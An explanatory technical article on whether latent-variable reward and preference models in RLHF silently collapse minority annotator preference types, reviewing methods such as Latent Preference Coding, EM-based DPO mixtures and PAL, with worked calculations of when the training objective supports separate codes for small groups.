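# Do latent preference models silently collapse minority preference types?

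## What is a latent preference model, and what does it mean for a preference type to collapse?

A latent preference model is a reward model or a language model that learns hidden variables to represent differences in what people prefer. Researchers developed such models because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting a chatbot to human judgements, learns a single set of preferences even though people disagree about which responses are good. The hidden variables allow a model to represent several sets of preferences, but they can stop capturing these differences during training. People with less common preferences then get a model fitted to the majority's preferences, possibly without any sign of it in the usual measurements.

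### One score for everybody

RLHF starts from pairwise comparisons. An annotator (a person, or in much of the research a simulated person) reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. A reward model turns a large pile of such picks into a number r for each response, on the assumption that the gap between two numbers fixes how often people choose one response over the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952:

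$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A wins 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Developers then train the language model, called the "policy" in this setting, to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to the reference model it started from.

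Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The Bradley-Terry formula applies to these scores as before.

The formula has no slot for who is choosing. A model of this kind is a single-reward model: each response gets one score for everybody. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer A and 20% prefer B, and that all of them are sure of their choice. The two groups are preference types, meaning groups whose members tend to make the same choices where others choose differently, and the smaller one is the minority type. The model has to pick one score gap Δ for both. The likelihood of the data peaks where σ(Δ) = 0.8, which gives

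$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

This is the same gap the model would learn if every annotator were slightly undecided and picked A four times out of five, so the gap can't distinguish a split population from a uniformly undecided one. At a 50/50 split, the gap is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants formal replies and another who wants casual ones, where the shared reward rates both replies about equally and satisfies neither user.

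Most disagreement between annotators does not appear to be noise, so treating it as wavering can do harm. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Reward models that the team trained on these data separated the scores of disputed pairs about as widely as those of agreed pairs, even when the training data kept every individual label.

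What the policy does with the gap depends on the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that without a penalty the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, even when only 51% of people prefer it. With the usual penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

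where x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the reference model and λ the strength of the penalty. Take a reference model that is indifferent between A and B. At λ = 1 the policy gives A 80% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the odds in favour of A are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Even the milder policy does not serve the two types separately: an annotator who wants B gets it one time in five, and so does everybody else. The policy favours A for everyone.

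*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when there are more than two responses, a single-reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that it beats the alternatives. In its hypothetical example, most users of a college admissions chatbot, perhaps 80%, come from high-income families. Most feedback therefore favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly disadvantages the students who needed the information.

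The election also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer one response, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5. The other 10% find that response offensive and value it at −10, against 0.5 for the alternative. The offensive response has an average value of −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative, yet it wins the Borda count by 0.53 to 0.47. Developers can apply such a rule without intending to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit rules for aggregating preferences.

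### Adding a variable for the annotator

Latent preference models are meant to fix this by letting the score depend on the annotator, without anyone having to label annotators in advance. A latent variable, z, is a quantity the model infers from data because nobody labelled it. Here it represents the annotator's type of preference. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), an encoder takes a set of one annotator's choices and infers a distribution over z. A decoder then scores each response given z, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, z). In the 80/20 case, a successful encoder would map the two types to different values of z. The decoder would score A above B at one value and B above A at the other, and the compromise gap of 1.39 would disappear.

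Variational Preference Learning uses a continuous vector for z. Other models, such as Latent Preference Coding, use a discrete z, which selects from a fixed-size codebook of learned vectors called codes.

A latent preference model needs some record of which choices came from the same annotator. Poddar and colleagues ask for several comparisons from each annotator, which developers can easily collect when annotators work in batches. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons are not enough to recover the average reward across types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a stronger result by Qin and colleagues, that no finite dataset of pairwise choices alone identifies the distribution of types, and that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. It is less clear how far this result applies to a model given many choices from each annotator, but it is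 a reason not to assume that the types an encoder finds are the ones that exist.

The usual training objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). In words, it is how well the model predicts an annotator's choices, minus a charge for the information that z carries about that annotator. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it in a form that, for one annotator h, comes to

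$$\text{ELBO}_h = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here D_h is the annotator's record of choices, y_w the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, and q the encoder's distribution over z. The prior p(z) is the model's distribution over z before it is given any choices. The first term averages the log-probability of the choices. The second subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior for this annotator. Training maximises the average of this objective over all annotators.

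Without the penalty for departing from the prior, the encoder could memorise each annotator's quirks and generalise badly. But the penalty also means that encoding information in z lowers the training loss only if it improves the decoder's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. If the decoder can predict most choices from the prompt and the responses alone, an encoder that returns the prior for every annotator incurs no penalty and loses little accuracy.

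### Four failures under one name

"Collapse" can refer to at least four different things, and any one of them can occur without the other three.

Posterior collapse is the case where z carries no usable information and the decoder ignores it. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses a model that adds an adjustment, computed from z, to a base prediction shared by all users. If the adjustment is the same for everyone, all users get the same prediction. Kim and Kim define the failure as this return to a single-reward model. Every annotator loses personalisation, though members of the majority may hardly notice, because the shared reward is already close to their own. In a discrete model, this can happen even when the whole codebook is in use, if the decoder gives the same scores for every code.

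A model can instead use only a few of its codes, which is called codebook collapse. The term comes from vector quantization, a technique for compressing images and audio that replaces the encoder's output with the nearest code. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, describe it as a large fraction of the codes staying unused during training, and *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) adds that it can be especially severe in large codebooks. In a preference model, codebook collapse may do no harm. For example, a model with 64 codes that uses only two, one for each of two preference types, has a badly collapsed codebook but still serves everyone.

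Merging affects minorities more directly, because the minority type gets the same code as the majority, however many codes are in use. The model might use all 64 codes, and the decoder might depend heavily on them, while the codes divide annotators only by how long or how formal they like a response. An annotator who differs from the majority on something else, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request, would then share a code with majority annotators who like responses of similar length. Counting active codes would not reveal this. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (2026) found a loosely similar problem in an audio model, WavTokenizer, which used 100% of its 4,096 codes but only 4 effective dimensions out of 512. This is a different defect from merging, but it too would be missed by measuring only code usage.

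In the last kind of failure, the encoder identifies the type and the decoder scores responses correctly for it, but the final policy does not act on it. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested personalised reward models by using them to steer a language model's choice of each token. A reward model's accuracy correlated only weakly with whether the steered model ranked the right responses higher (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, of 0.08 to 0.31). They then had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points produced output of almost identical quality.

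The link between reward and behaviour sometimes holds. On a summarisation dataset, one method, LoRE, had a ranking accuracy 16 to 20 points higher than the unsteered model's. The title-writing test concerns individual style, so it is evidence about the step from reward to behaviour, not about minority types as such. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found that ordinary reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different policies.

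There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble at this step. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's bias passes into the policy even when the reward model is perfect, and that in the extreme, minority preferences have no effect on the policy. The same formula applies to a personalised reward. Suppose the decoder correctly predicts that a minority annotator prefers B to A with odds of 4 to 1, but the reference model produces A 99 times as often as B. At λ = 1, the personalised policy still produces B less than 4% of the time.

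### What "silently" means

A collapse is silent when training loss, average accuracy and benchmark scores all stay normal. Some failures called collapse are not silent. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports "VPL posterior collapse" in two simulated robotics environments where the encoder began to output NaN ("not a number") and training visibly broke down.

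The training loss does not reveal the collapse in the quiet case. If the model stops using z in the 80/20 example, the information penalty falls to zero and the prediction loss settles at about 0.50 per comparison (in natural-log units), the lowest a single score can reach. A model given each annotator's type could bring the prediction loss close to zero. With real annotators, though, nobody knows in advance how much of the remaining loss is noise and how much comes from a type the model has missed, so a loss curve that flattens too early looks like one that has converged.

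Average accuracy is little better at revealing collapse. Suppose annotators split 80/20 on one pair in ten and agree on the rest. A model that predicts the majority's preference for everyone gets 98% of all choices right. It gets 90% of minority annotators' choices right, but none of their choices on the pairs where they disagree with the majority.

Kim and Kim's measurements on simulated annotators show that average accuracy can change very little when a model stops using its latent variable. With four preference types and a 3-billion-parameter model, Variational Preference Learning had no active latent dimensions, meaning that the encoder's inferred mean did not vary across annotators. It predicted 57.03% of choices correctly, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicted 57.07%. The comparison shows that the latent variable was adding nothing, but someone who saw only the 57% might think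 the dataset was hard. Higher accuracy was possible, since Kim and Kim's modified method reached 61.56%. With two types, accuracy was 62.04% at a setting where the latent variable was inactive and 62.37% at one where 88% of its dimensions were active. These runs concern the loss of the whole latent variable. Losing one small type while the others survive should change average accuracy even less, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

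Benchmarks usually score a model against one preferred answer per item, which tends to be the majority's. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that pools of annotators disagree widely on individual items and that small leaderboards hide this disagreement. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a harder benchmark built around individual users, the best general-purpose model stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. Models that saw no user profile still scored above chance, which the paper attributes to partial overlap with personal preferences. A model can therefore score respectably on a personalisation test without any information about the user.

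## How do discrete models decide which code a preference gets?

A minority type can have its own code only if the model assigns codes using information that distinguishes its members from everyone else. Some discrete models use only the prompt, so two people who disagree about the same prompt get the same codes, however large the codebook is. Others use a record of each annotator's choices, which can distinguish people but requires enough choices from each of them. Latent Preference Coding uses the prompt, although during training it also uses the annotator's choice.

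### Latent Preference Coding, step by step

Gong, Guan and colleagues (2025) designed *Latent Preference Coding* to represent the several factors behind a judgement, such as helpfulness and safety, without anyone having to list or weight them by hand. The right weights can depend on small details of the prompt. For example, safety matters less when someone asks how to kill a Python process than when someone asks how to kill a person. The method adds a codebook and two small networks to an ordinary language model.

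The codebook holds K learned vectors, e₁ to e_K. Each has the same number of dimensions as the model's hidden state, the vector it uses to compute its next word. Each code is supposed to stand for one factor, but the training data has no labels for the factors.

The posterior network works on a finished comparison. The language model processes the prompt x twice, once followed by the chosen response y_w and once followed by the rejected response y_l. The network joins the two final hidden states and converts them into a probability for each code:

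$$q(z \mid x, y_w \succ y_l) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{MLP}_{\text{post}}([h_{x,y_w};\, h_{x,y_l}])\big)$$

The prior network has the same kind of output but receives only the prompt:

$$p(z \mid x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{MLP}_{\text{prior}}(h_x)\big)$$

A deployed model needs the second network because a new user's prompt comes without a pair of ranked responses. Training therefore uses the ELBO's penalty for the distance between q and p to push the two networks together. The prior in the earlier ELBO was the same for every annotator and prompt. Here it depends on the prompt, so the penalty applies only to information in z that the prompt can't predict, including anything the choice reveals about the person who made it. Gong and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and chose 0.05.

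Picking a single code outright would block training, because gradients can't pass through a hard choice. The model uses a standard workaround called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the log-probability of each code and then applies a softmax. The result is a set of K positive weights that sum to 1, and training can adjust them smoothly. These weights, c₁ to c_K, mix the codes into one vector:

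$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k e_k, \qquad c = g\cdot \text{GS}\big(p(z \mid x)\big) + (1-g)\cdot \text{GS}\big(q(z \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)\big)$$

Here GS is the Gumbel-softmax step and g is a number between 0 and 1, so a preference gets a blend of codes even though the codebook is discrete.

The language model adds z to its hidden state, h, at every position in the response, just before the last layer converts that state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. In Llama and Mistral models, this last layer is a linear map, W, so W(h + z) = Wh + Wz. A given blend of codes therefore adds the same adjustment, Wz, to the vocabulary scores at every position. This can make some words more likely throughout a response, but everything else depends on the rest of the network, which never receives z.

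Training raises g steadily from 0, where the posterior network alone sets the blend, to 1, where the prior network does. The codes benefit early on from the posterior network's accuracy, which comes from seeing which response was preferred. By the end, the language model has trained with the prior network, the only one of the two available after training. The procedure needs two passes through the language model per comparison, the same number as DPO.

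### What the codes add

Gong and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four model-written responses each. For each prompt, they used the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. GPT-4 assigned the scores, so the data contain no population of annotators with different tastes. They tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two related training methods with different loss functions, IPO and SimPO. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly. Each cell lists the results for no latent variable, discrete codes and a continuous latent variable, in that order.

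| Training method | Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.3 / 70.8 / 69.5 | 70.1 / 69.9 / 69.7 | 71.9 / 73.4 / 71.4 |
| IPO | 68.0 / 70.6 / 69.7 | 68.3 / 70.3 / 70.1 | 74.2 / 74.7 / 73.4 |
| SimPO | 69.2 / 71.8 / 71.0 | 74.1 / 73.2 / 72.9 | 73.5 / 75.6 / 73.1 |

Discrete codes raised accuracy in seven of the nine cases, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, and lowered it in two, both on Llama3-8B-Instruct. These differences are small for a test of 1,000 pairs, where the standard error of a single accuracy near 70% is about 1.4 points, although comparing two models on the same pairs is somewhat more precise. On downstream benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, the codes raised the average score in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. The codes therefore probably help, but none of these scores measures whether they separate kinds of people.

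The discrete version beat the continuous one in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and in five of them the continuous version did worse than a model with no latent variable. Gong and colleagues mention that discrete latents have a reputation for resisting posterior collapse, but say they chose them mainly for simplicity and stable training. The accuracy gap is equally consistent with a continuous latent that collapsed and one that stayed active but only added noise. The comparison doesn't measure how much information each latent carried, which would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

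The same difficulty affects the test of codebook size. With DPO on Llama3-8B, accuracy rose as the codebook grew from 8 codes, peaked at around 32 to 64, and declined gradually up to 256. Gong and colleagues suggest that the model may fail to use such a large latent space with limited data, or that it may overfit. Many codes would go unused in the first case but be used to fit noise in the second. The paper reports no code-usage statistics, such as a count of active codes or code perplexity (the effective number of codes in use), so we can't tell from its results which happened or how many codes were in use at the best codebook size.

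In another experiment, Gong and colleagues reversed a random share of the training labels, so that the worse response counted as the better one, and then tested on unreversed labels. Latent Preference Coding beat plain DPO at every share of reversed labels, and at 50% its lead was larger than with ordinary data. However, they also appended a special marker to the prompt of every reversed pair, so the prior network could learn to give marked prompts different codes from unmarked ones. Without the marker, a 50% reversal would leave nothing to learn, since each response would win half the time. The experiment shows that codes can separate opposite preferences when the prompt is marked to show which one applies, but members of a minority type do not usually mark their prompts in this way.

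Gong and colleagues also report a less prominent test that is closer to hidden disagreement. UltraFeedback has separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and they built training pairs by choosing between two of these criteria at random, with equal probability. They don't describe any marker showing which criterion was used. The codes changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.6 points across twelve comparisons, and most changes were half a point or less. This result is much weaker support for the claim that the codes disentangle conflicting preferences, and because the two criteria were equally likely, the test still has no minority preference.

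Finally, the team plotted the latent vectors that the prior network produced for 100 prompts from each of UltraFeedback's sources, and the vectors formed distinct clusters by source. They take this as evidence that the codes capture differences in preference, because different sources emphasise different qualities. But the sources also contain different kinds of prompt, and the prior network receives only the prompt. A network that had learned only to recognise topics and formats could therefore produce the same clusters.

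### Two annotators, one prompt

Take again the case in which, for one prompt, 80% of annotators prefer response A and 20% prefer B. To keep the arithmetic short, let the codebook have two codes. The posterior network, which receives the choice, puts 90% on code 1 for someone who chose A and 90% on code 2 for someone who chose B. The prior network has to give one answer for both. The answer that minimises the average penalty is the average of the posteriors:

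$$p(\text{code 1} \mid x) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The schedule then closes the gap between the two groups. Ignoring the Gumbel noise, the weight on code 1 starts at 0.90 for the majority and 0.10 for the minority. Halfway through training, the weights are 0.82 and 0.42 if the prior network has already settled at 0.74. At the end, both are 0.74. The finished model therefore uses the same distribution over codes for both groups when they send this prompt. It samples its blend of codes from that distribution, so the minority's code may carry more weight in some replies, but this happens no more often for minority annotators than for anyone else.

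This merging is by design. In a footnote, Gong and colleagues put differences between populations outside the paper's scope and leave a personalised version to future work. The model is meant to learn what a prompt calls for, so it would be unfair to fault it for not separating groups of people, and it would be a mistake to read its codes as such groups.

The prompt can still carry some information about the person. If members of a minority type ask about different subjects or write in a different language, the prior network can use that difference to give their prompts different codes. A developer could also add a description of the user to the prompt. Both cases depend on something in the prompt that correlates with the preference, so people with the same prompts get the same code even if they want different answers.

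Other models share the restriction in a milder form. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train K separate reward functions, called heads, and combine their predictions with weights that depend on the prompt:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(z = k \mid x)\; \sigma\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big)$$

An extra penalty pushes the weights towards equality so that no head dominates. Shen and colleagues deliberately include conflicts in some of the training data. They turn ratings on several criteria into separate pairs, drop the pairs on which every criterion agrees, and mix the rest, so the same two responses can appear with opposite labels. Different heads may learn the different criteria, but no one can determine from the prompt which head applies to whom.

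A second training stage addresses this by giving the weighting network some context about the user, such as an instruction, demographic data or a history of interactions. It learns from a small set of comparisons with that context attached. For each comparison, the target weight of head k is proportional to

$$\omega_k\, e^{-L_k/\tau} = \omega_k\, p_k^{1/\tau}$$

where ω_k is the head's previous weight, p_k is the probability it gave to the observed choice, L_k = −log p_k, and τ controls how fast the weights move. At τ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, with the old weights as the prior. Within this scheme, a head for a minority preference could exist after the first stage and remain out of its users' reach until the second.

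*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) also fits a mixture. Its posterior over components depends on the prompt and the two ranked responses, but not on the annotator. Opposite choices can therefore be assigned to different components during training, but a person's other choices don't affect the assignment. The paper proves that its training procedure converges to a stationary point of the ELBO. This doesn't guarantee that the model captures minority preferences, because a solution in which every component has learned the same compromise can also be a stationary point.

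### Assigning codes to people

If the records identify who made each choice, a model can combine each person's choices. Shirali and colleagues show that two choices labelled as coming from the same person are enough to estimate how much rewards vary across people. Several designs assign the code to the person. For example, *EpiPersona* (2026) maps an inferred persona to a vector in a codebook, and *CURP* (2026) builds codebooks from users' past behaviour.

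The clearest version of the assignment step comes from a much older statistical method, expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing each person's type and refitting a model for each type. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply it to DPO. They start from K copies of one language model, one for each type, and equal shares of 1/K. The expectation step then computes the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

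$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{j} P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_{j} P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}$$

η_k is the current estimate of type k's share of the annotators, and P_k is the probability of a choice under type k's copy. The maximization step sets each share to the average of its γ values and trains type k's copy by DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighting annotator i's comparisons by γ_{i,k}.

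Chidambaram and colleagues' derivation assumes that prompts are assigned to annotators at random, so the prompt is independent of the annotator's type. Latent Preference Coding assumes nearly the opposite, that the prompt accurately reflects the preferences at work. If the first assumption holds exactly, a prior network that sees only the prompt has no information about the annotator's type.

Take two types, a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%, and an annotator whose choice is four times likelier under the minority's model than under the majority's. After one such choice, the probability that the annotator belongs to the minority is

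$$\frac{0.1 \times 4}{0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{0.4}{1.3} \approx 31\%$$

After three, the factor of 4 becomes 4³ = 64, and the probability is 6.4/7.3, or about 88%. The next table adds a 1% minority.

| Choices favouring the minority model | Minority share 10% | Minority share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 31% | 4% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 88% | 39% |
| 5 | 99% | 91% |

A smaller group needs more evidence per person, but cutting its share by a factor of ten adds fewer than two informative choices. A comparison provides no evidence when both models predict the same choice with the same confidence, because the ratio is then 1 and the probabilities don't change. If the types disagree on one pair in ten, an annotator needs about 30 comparisons to supply three informative choices. A choice that points the other way by the same factor cancels one of them.

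The 31% also shows why models that treat each comparison separately are at a disadvantage. The second row of the table is their limit, however many choices the same person has made.

These probabilities determine how much each copy learns from each annotator. Suppose minority annotators choose B on disputed pairs 80% of the time and majority annotators 20% of the time, which gives the ratio of four. With one disputed comparison per annotator, only about 25% of the weight that trains the minority's copy comes from actual minority annotators. The rest comes from the much larger majority, some of whom also chose B. The minority's share rises to 57% with three disputed comparisons per annotator and 93% with ten. This calculation assumes that both copies are already correct, which they are not during real training. A minority copy that learns mostly from majority annotators will tend to drift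 towards the majority's preferences, which makes the next round of assignments less certain.

Some methods use hard clustering, which puts each annotator in exactly one group. MaxMin-RLHF (2024), which tries to serve the worst-off group, is an example. A hard rule that took the shares into account would put the annotator at 31% in the majority, so the minority's copy would learn nothing from that person.

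The outcome also depends on the starting point. If all K copies start out identical, every annotator gets the same γ for every type, and every copy receives the same update. The copies then stay identical, and the model is equivalent to one with a single reward. Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough clustering of the annotators to avoid this, and they list sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation.

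Their first experiment used simulated annotators based on national opinion polls. Of 1,500 training annotators, each answering 32 questions, 15% followed the answers given in Britain, 20% in Indonesia, 30% in Mexico and 35% in Pakistan. The mixture was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain, the smallest group (71.0% vs. 68.1%), and for Pakistan (76.7% vs. 75.4%). It was less accurate for Indonesia (71.5% vs. 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% vs. 75.4%).

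The British result is encouraging but doesn't establish that British annotators had a code of their own. The evaluation selects whichever copy best fits each country's data, so two countries could be scored with the same copy. This selection also relies on country labels that a deployed system would lack. In addition, the British group, at 15%, is not very small.

A second experiment used three artificial personalities, with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, and gave each annotator only one choice. The first two personalities had exactly opposite tastes. The mixture predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly for these two, compared with 76.0% and 77.3% for models trained with the true type labels. One choice per person was too little here even for groups of 30%, partly because of the limit, noted earlier, on what pairwise choices can reveal about types.

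### Combinations of prototypes

EM treats types as separate boxes, with uncertainty about which box a person is in. PAL, the method that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *PAL*, instead lets people lie between types. It learns K prototypes, which play the part of codes, and describes user i by K weights that are never negative and sum to 1. In one variant each prototype is an ideal point, and a response scores better the closer it comes to the user's own weighted average of those points. In the other, each prototype is a function of the prompt:

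$$r_i(x, y) = \Big\langle f(y),\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, g_k(x) \Big\rangle$$

Here f turns a response into a vector, g_k(x) is prototype k's preference vector for prompt x, and the brackets measure how well the two match. In this variant, the ranking depends on both the prompt, which changes each prototype's preference vector, and the user, who has their own weights, so two users with the same prompt can get opposite rankings. For a new user, PAL fits only the K weights to that user's choices and freezes everything else.

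The main text experiment used comparisons of Reddit summaries with artificial preferences. A majority of annotators always preferred the longer summary, and a minority always preferred the shorter one. With two prototypes, the larger PAL model correctly predicted 92.8% of choices for users in the training data and 91.6% for new users, after ten choices from each new user. Plain DPO reached 58.9% and 55.4%. Another personalised method reached 91% for users in the training data but about 55% for new users, because it treated all new users alike.

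PAL could hardly have scored above 90% here while ignoring the minority, unless the minority was tiny. A model that always predicted the longer summary would have an accuracy equal to the majority's share, so if DPO had learned that rule, its 59% accuracy would imply a minority of about 40%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that person-level weights can separate two large groups that differ on one obvious feature, but little evidence about a type held by 2% of annotators.

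Results on real human choices are less clear. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL beat the previous best model even with K = 1, when all users share one prototype and there is no personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that such datasets contain little real diversity, since developers often collect them under strict rubrics and a few users supply much of the data. To test PAL on diverse preferences, they had to create them by applying colour filters to the images and simulating one group that liked red tones and another that liked blue. PAL then reached 95.2%, against 75.4% for a single-reward model.

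Chen and colleagues also prove that, given enough training users, the number of choices needed per user grows with the number of prototypes, K, rather than with the much larger dimension of the response vectors. This is why ten or twenty choices can be enough. But the guarantee is for the average error over users, so the error for a small group can still be large.

PAL's weights can only produce points between the prototypes, within their convex hull, so it cannot represent minorities whose preferences fall outside. Suppose two prototypes represent ideal lengths of 50 and 200 words. PAL can represent a user who wants 100 words by weighting the prototypes two thirds and one third, without a dedicated prototype. For a user who wants 20 words, the closest it can come is 50, no matter how many choices that user provides. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model will not generalise to new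 users outside the hull, and they propose adding prototypes over time as future work. Types with extreme or unusual preferences are the most exposed to this failure, unless the training data included enough of them to move a prototype towards them.

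## When does the training objective support a separate code for a small group?

In principle, giving a preference type its own code raises the ELBO however rare the type is, as long as some annotators make at least two choices that reveal it. The best possible model therefore need not drop a minority. But the gain can be tiny relative to the training loss, and it shrinks faster for small groups than for large ones as choices get noisier or the information penalty gets heavier.

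### A worked case

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose there are two preference types, and the minority type makes up a share p of the annotators. The types agree on most pairs of responses but make opposite choices on a fraction d of all pairs, called the disputed pairs. Annotators always choose the response their type prefers. Each annotator judges n random pairs, of which k are disputed, so k varies from person to person and averages nd. Assume also that the decoder can learn which pairs are disputed and which response each type prefers, so the only open question is whether the types get separate codes.

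A model without separate codes has to hedge. On a disputed pair, its best prediction is the majority's choice with probability 1 − p, and its average loss is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Over k disputed pairs the loss comes to kH(p). Agreed pairs add nothing.

With separate codes, one disputed choice is enough for the encoder to identify the annotator's type, and the decoder then predicts every choice correctly. The prediction loss is zero, but the information penalty now applies. If the prior gives the codes the same shares as the types have in the population, the penalty is ln(1/p) for a minority annotator and ln(1/(1−p)) for a majority one, which averages H(p). An annotator with no disputed pairs incurs no penalty, because the encoder can return the prior without harming any prediction. Separate codes therefore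 save kH(p) and cost H(p) whenever k is at least 1. The average gain per annotator is

$$\Delta\text{ELBO} = H(p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(k-1,\,0)\big] = H(p)\,\big(nd - 1 + (1-d)^n\big)$$

The first disputed choice only covers the penalty, and each one after it is a net gain.

With eight comparisons per annotator and one pair in ten disputed, the gain from a separate code is about 0.160 nats per annotator when the types are equally common and 0.046 when the minority's share is 5%. The objective still favors a separate code for the small group, but by less than a third as much. With one comparison per annotator, the gain is zero whatever the minority's share, because nobody can make a second disputed choice.

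The number of comparisons per annotator matters more than the size of the group. Going from 8 to 32 comparisons raises the 5% minority's figure almost tenfold, to 0.44, while making the group ten times larger raises it 3.5-fold. Even if the total number of comparisons is fixed, asking a quarter as many annotators four times as many questions each would multiply the total gain by about 2.4.

The result depends on a prior that can match the types' shares. If a developer provides only two codes and fixes the prior at equal weight on each, full separation carries a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for every annotator with a disputed choice. For the 5% minority, that is about 0.24 nats per annotator worse than having no separate codes. The best model in this setting merges the types even though it uses both codes. Given the code that minority annotators get, it predicts the *majority's* choice on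 disputed pairs about 90% of the time.

A larger codebook removes this problem. With 64 equally weighted codes, the model can use three for the minority, giving that group a prior share of 4.7%. MiCRo penalizes unequal head weights, which is a softer version of the constraint, so it could in principle work against small groups in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Noise and a heavier penalty

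Real annotators are inconsistent. Suppose each person chooses against their own type's preference on a fraction ε = 10% of disputed pairs. If the minority's share is 5%, a single choice of the minority's preferred response now comes from a majority annotator about two times in three. The encoder needs several such choices from an annotator to identify them as a minority type with confidence, and most annotators in the example make at most one disputed choice.

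The penalty can also have a weight, β, other than 1. Without noise, a weight of about 1.40 cancels the whole gain from full separation in the eight-comparison example, whatever the minority's share. With noise, it is more useful to ask whether a model that starts with the types merged has any incentive to pull them slightly apart. Expanding the objective around the merged solution shows that a small separation raises it only if

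$$\beta < 1 + (n-1)\,d\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{p(1-p)(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

Here m is the share of all disputed choices that go to the majority's response, and ρ is the correlation between two disputed choices by the same person. Without noise, ρ is 1 for every group size, but with noise it falls as the group gets smaller, because error then makes up more of the variation in choices. The table keeps n = 8 and d = 0.1.

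| Minority share | Gain per annotator, no noise | Gain per annotator, 10% noise | Highest β at which a small separation helps, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.160 | 0.054 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 0.115 | 0.033 | 1.37 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.007 | 1.18 |
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.0007 | 1.05 |

Noise reduces the gain by two thirds for a balanced split and by about 95% for a 1% minority. At β = 1.2, training from a merged start could still separate a 20% minority but not a 5% one, because small steps toward separation wouldn't improve the objective. A much larger separation might still score better than the merged solution, but training wouldn't reach it through small steps.

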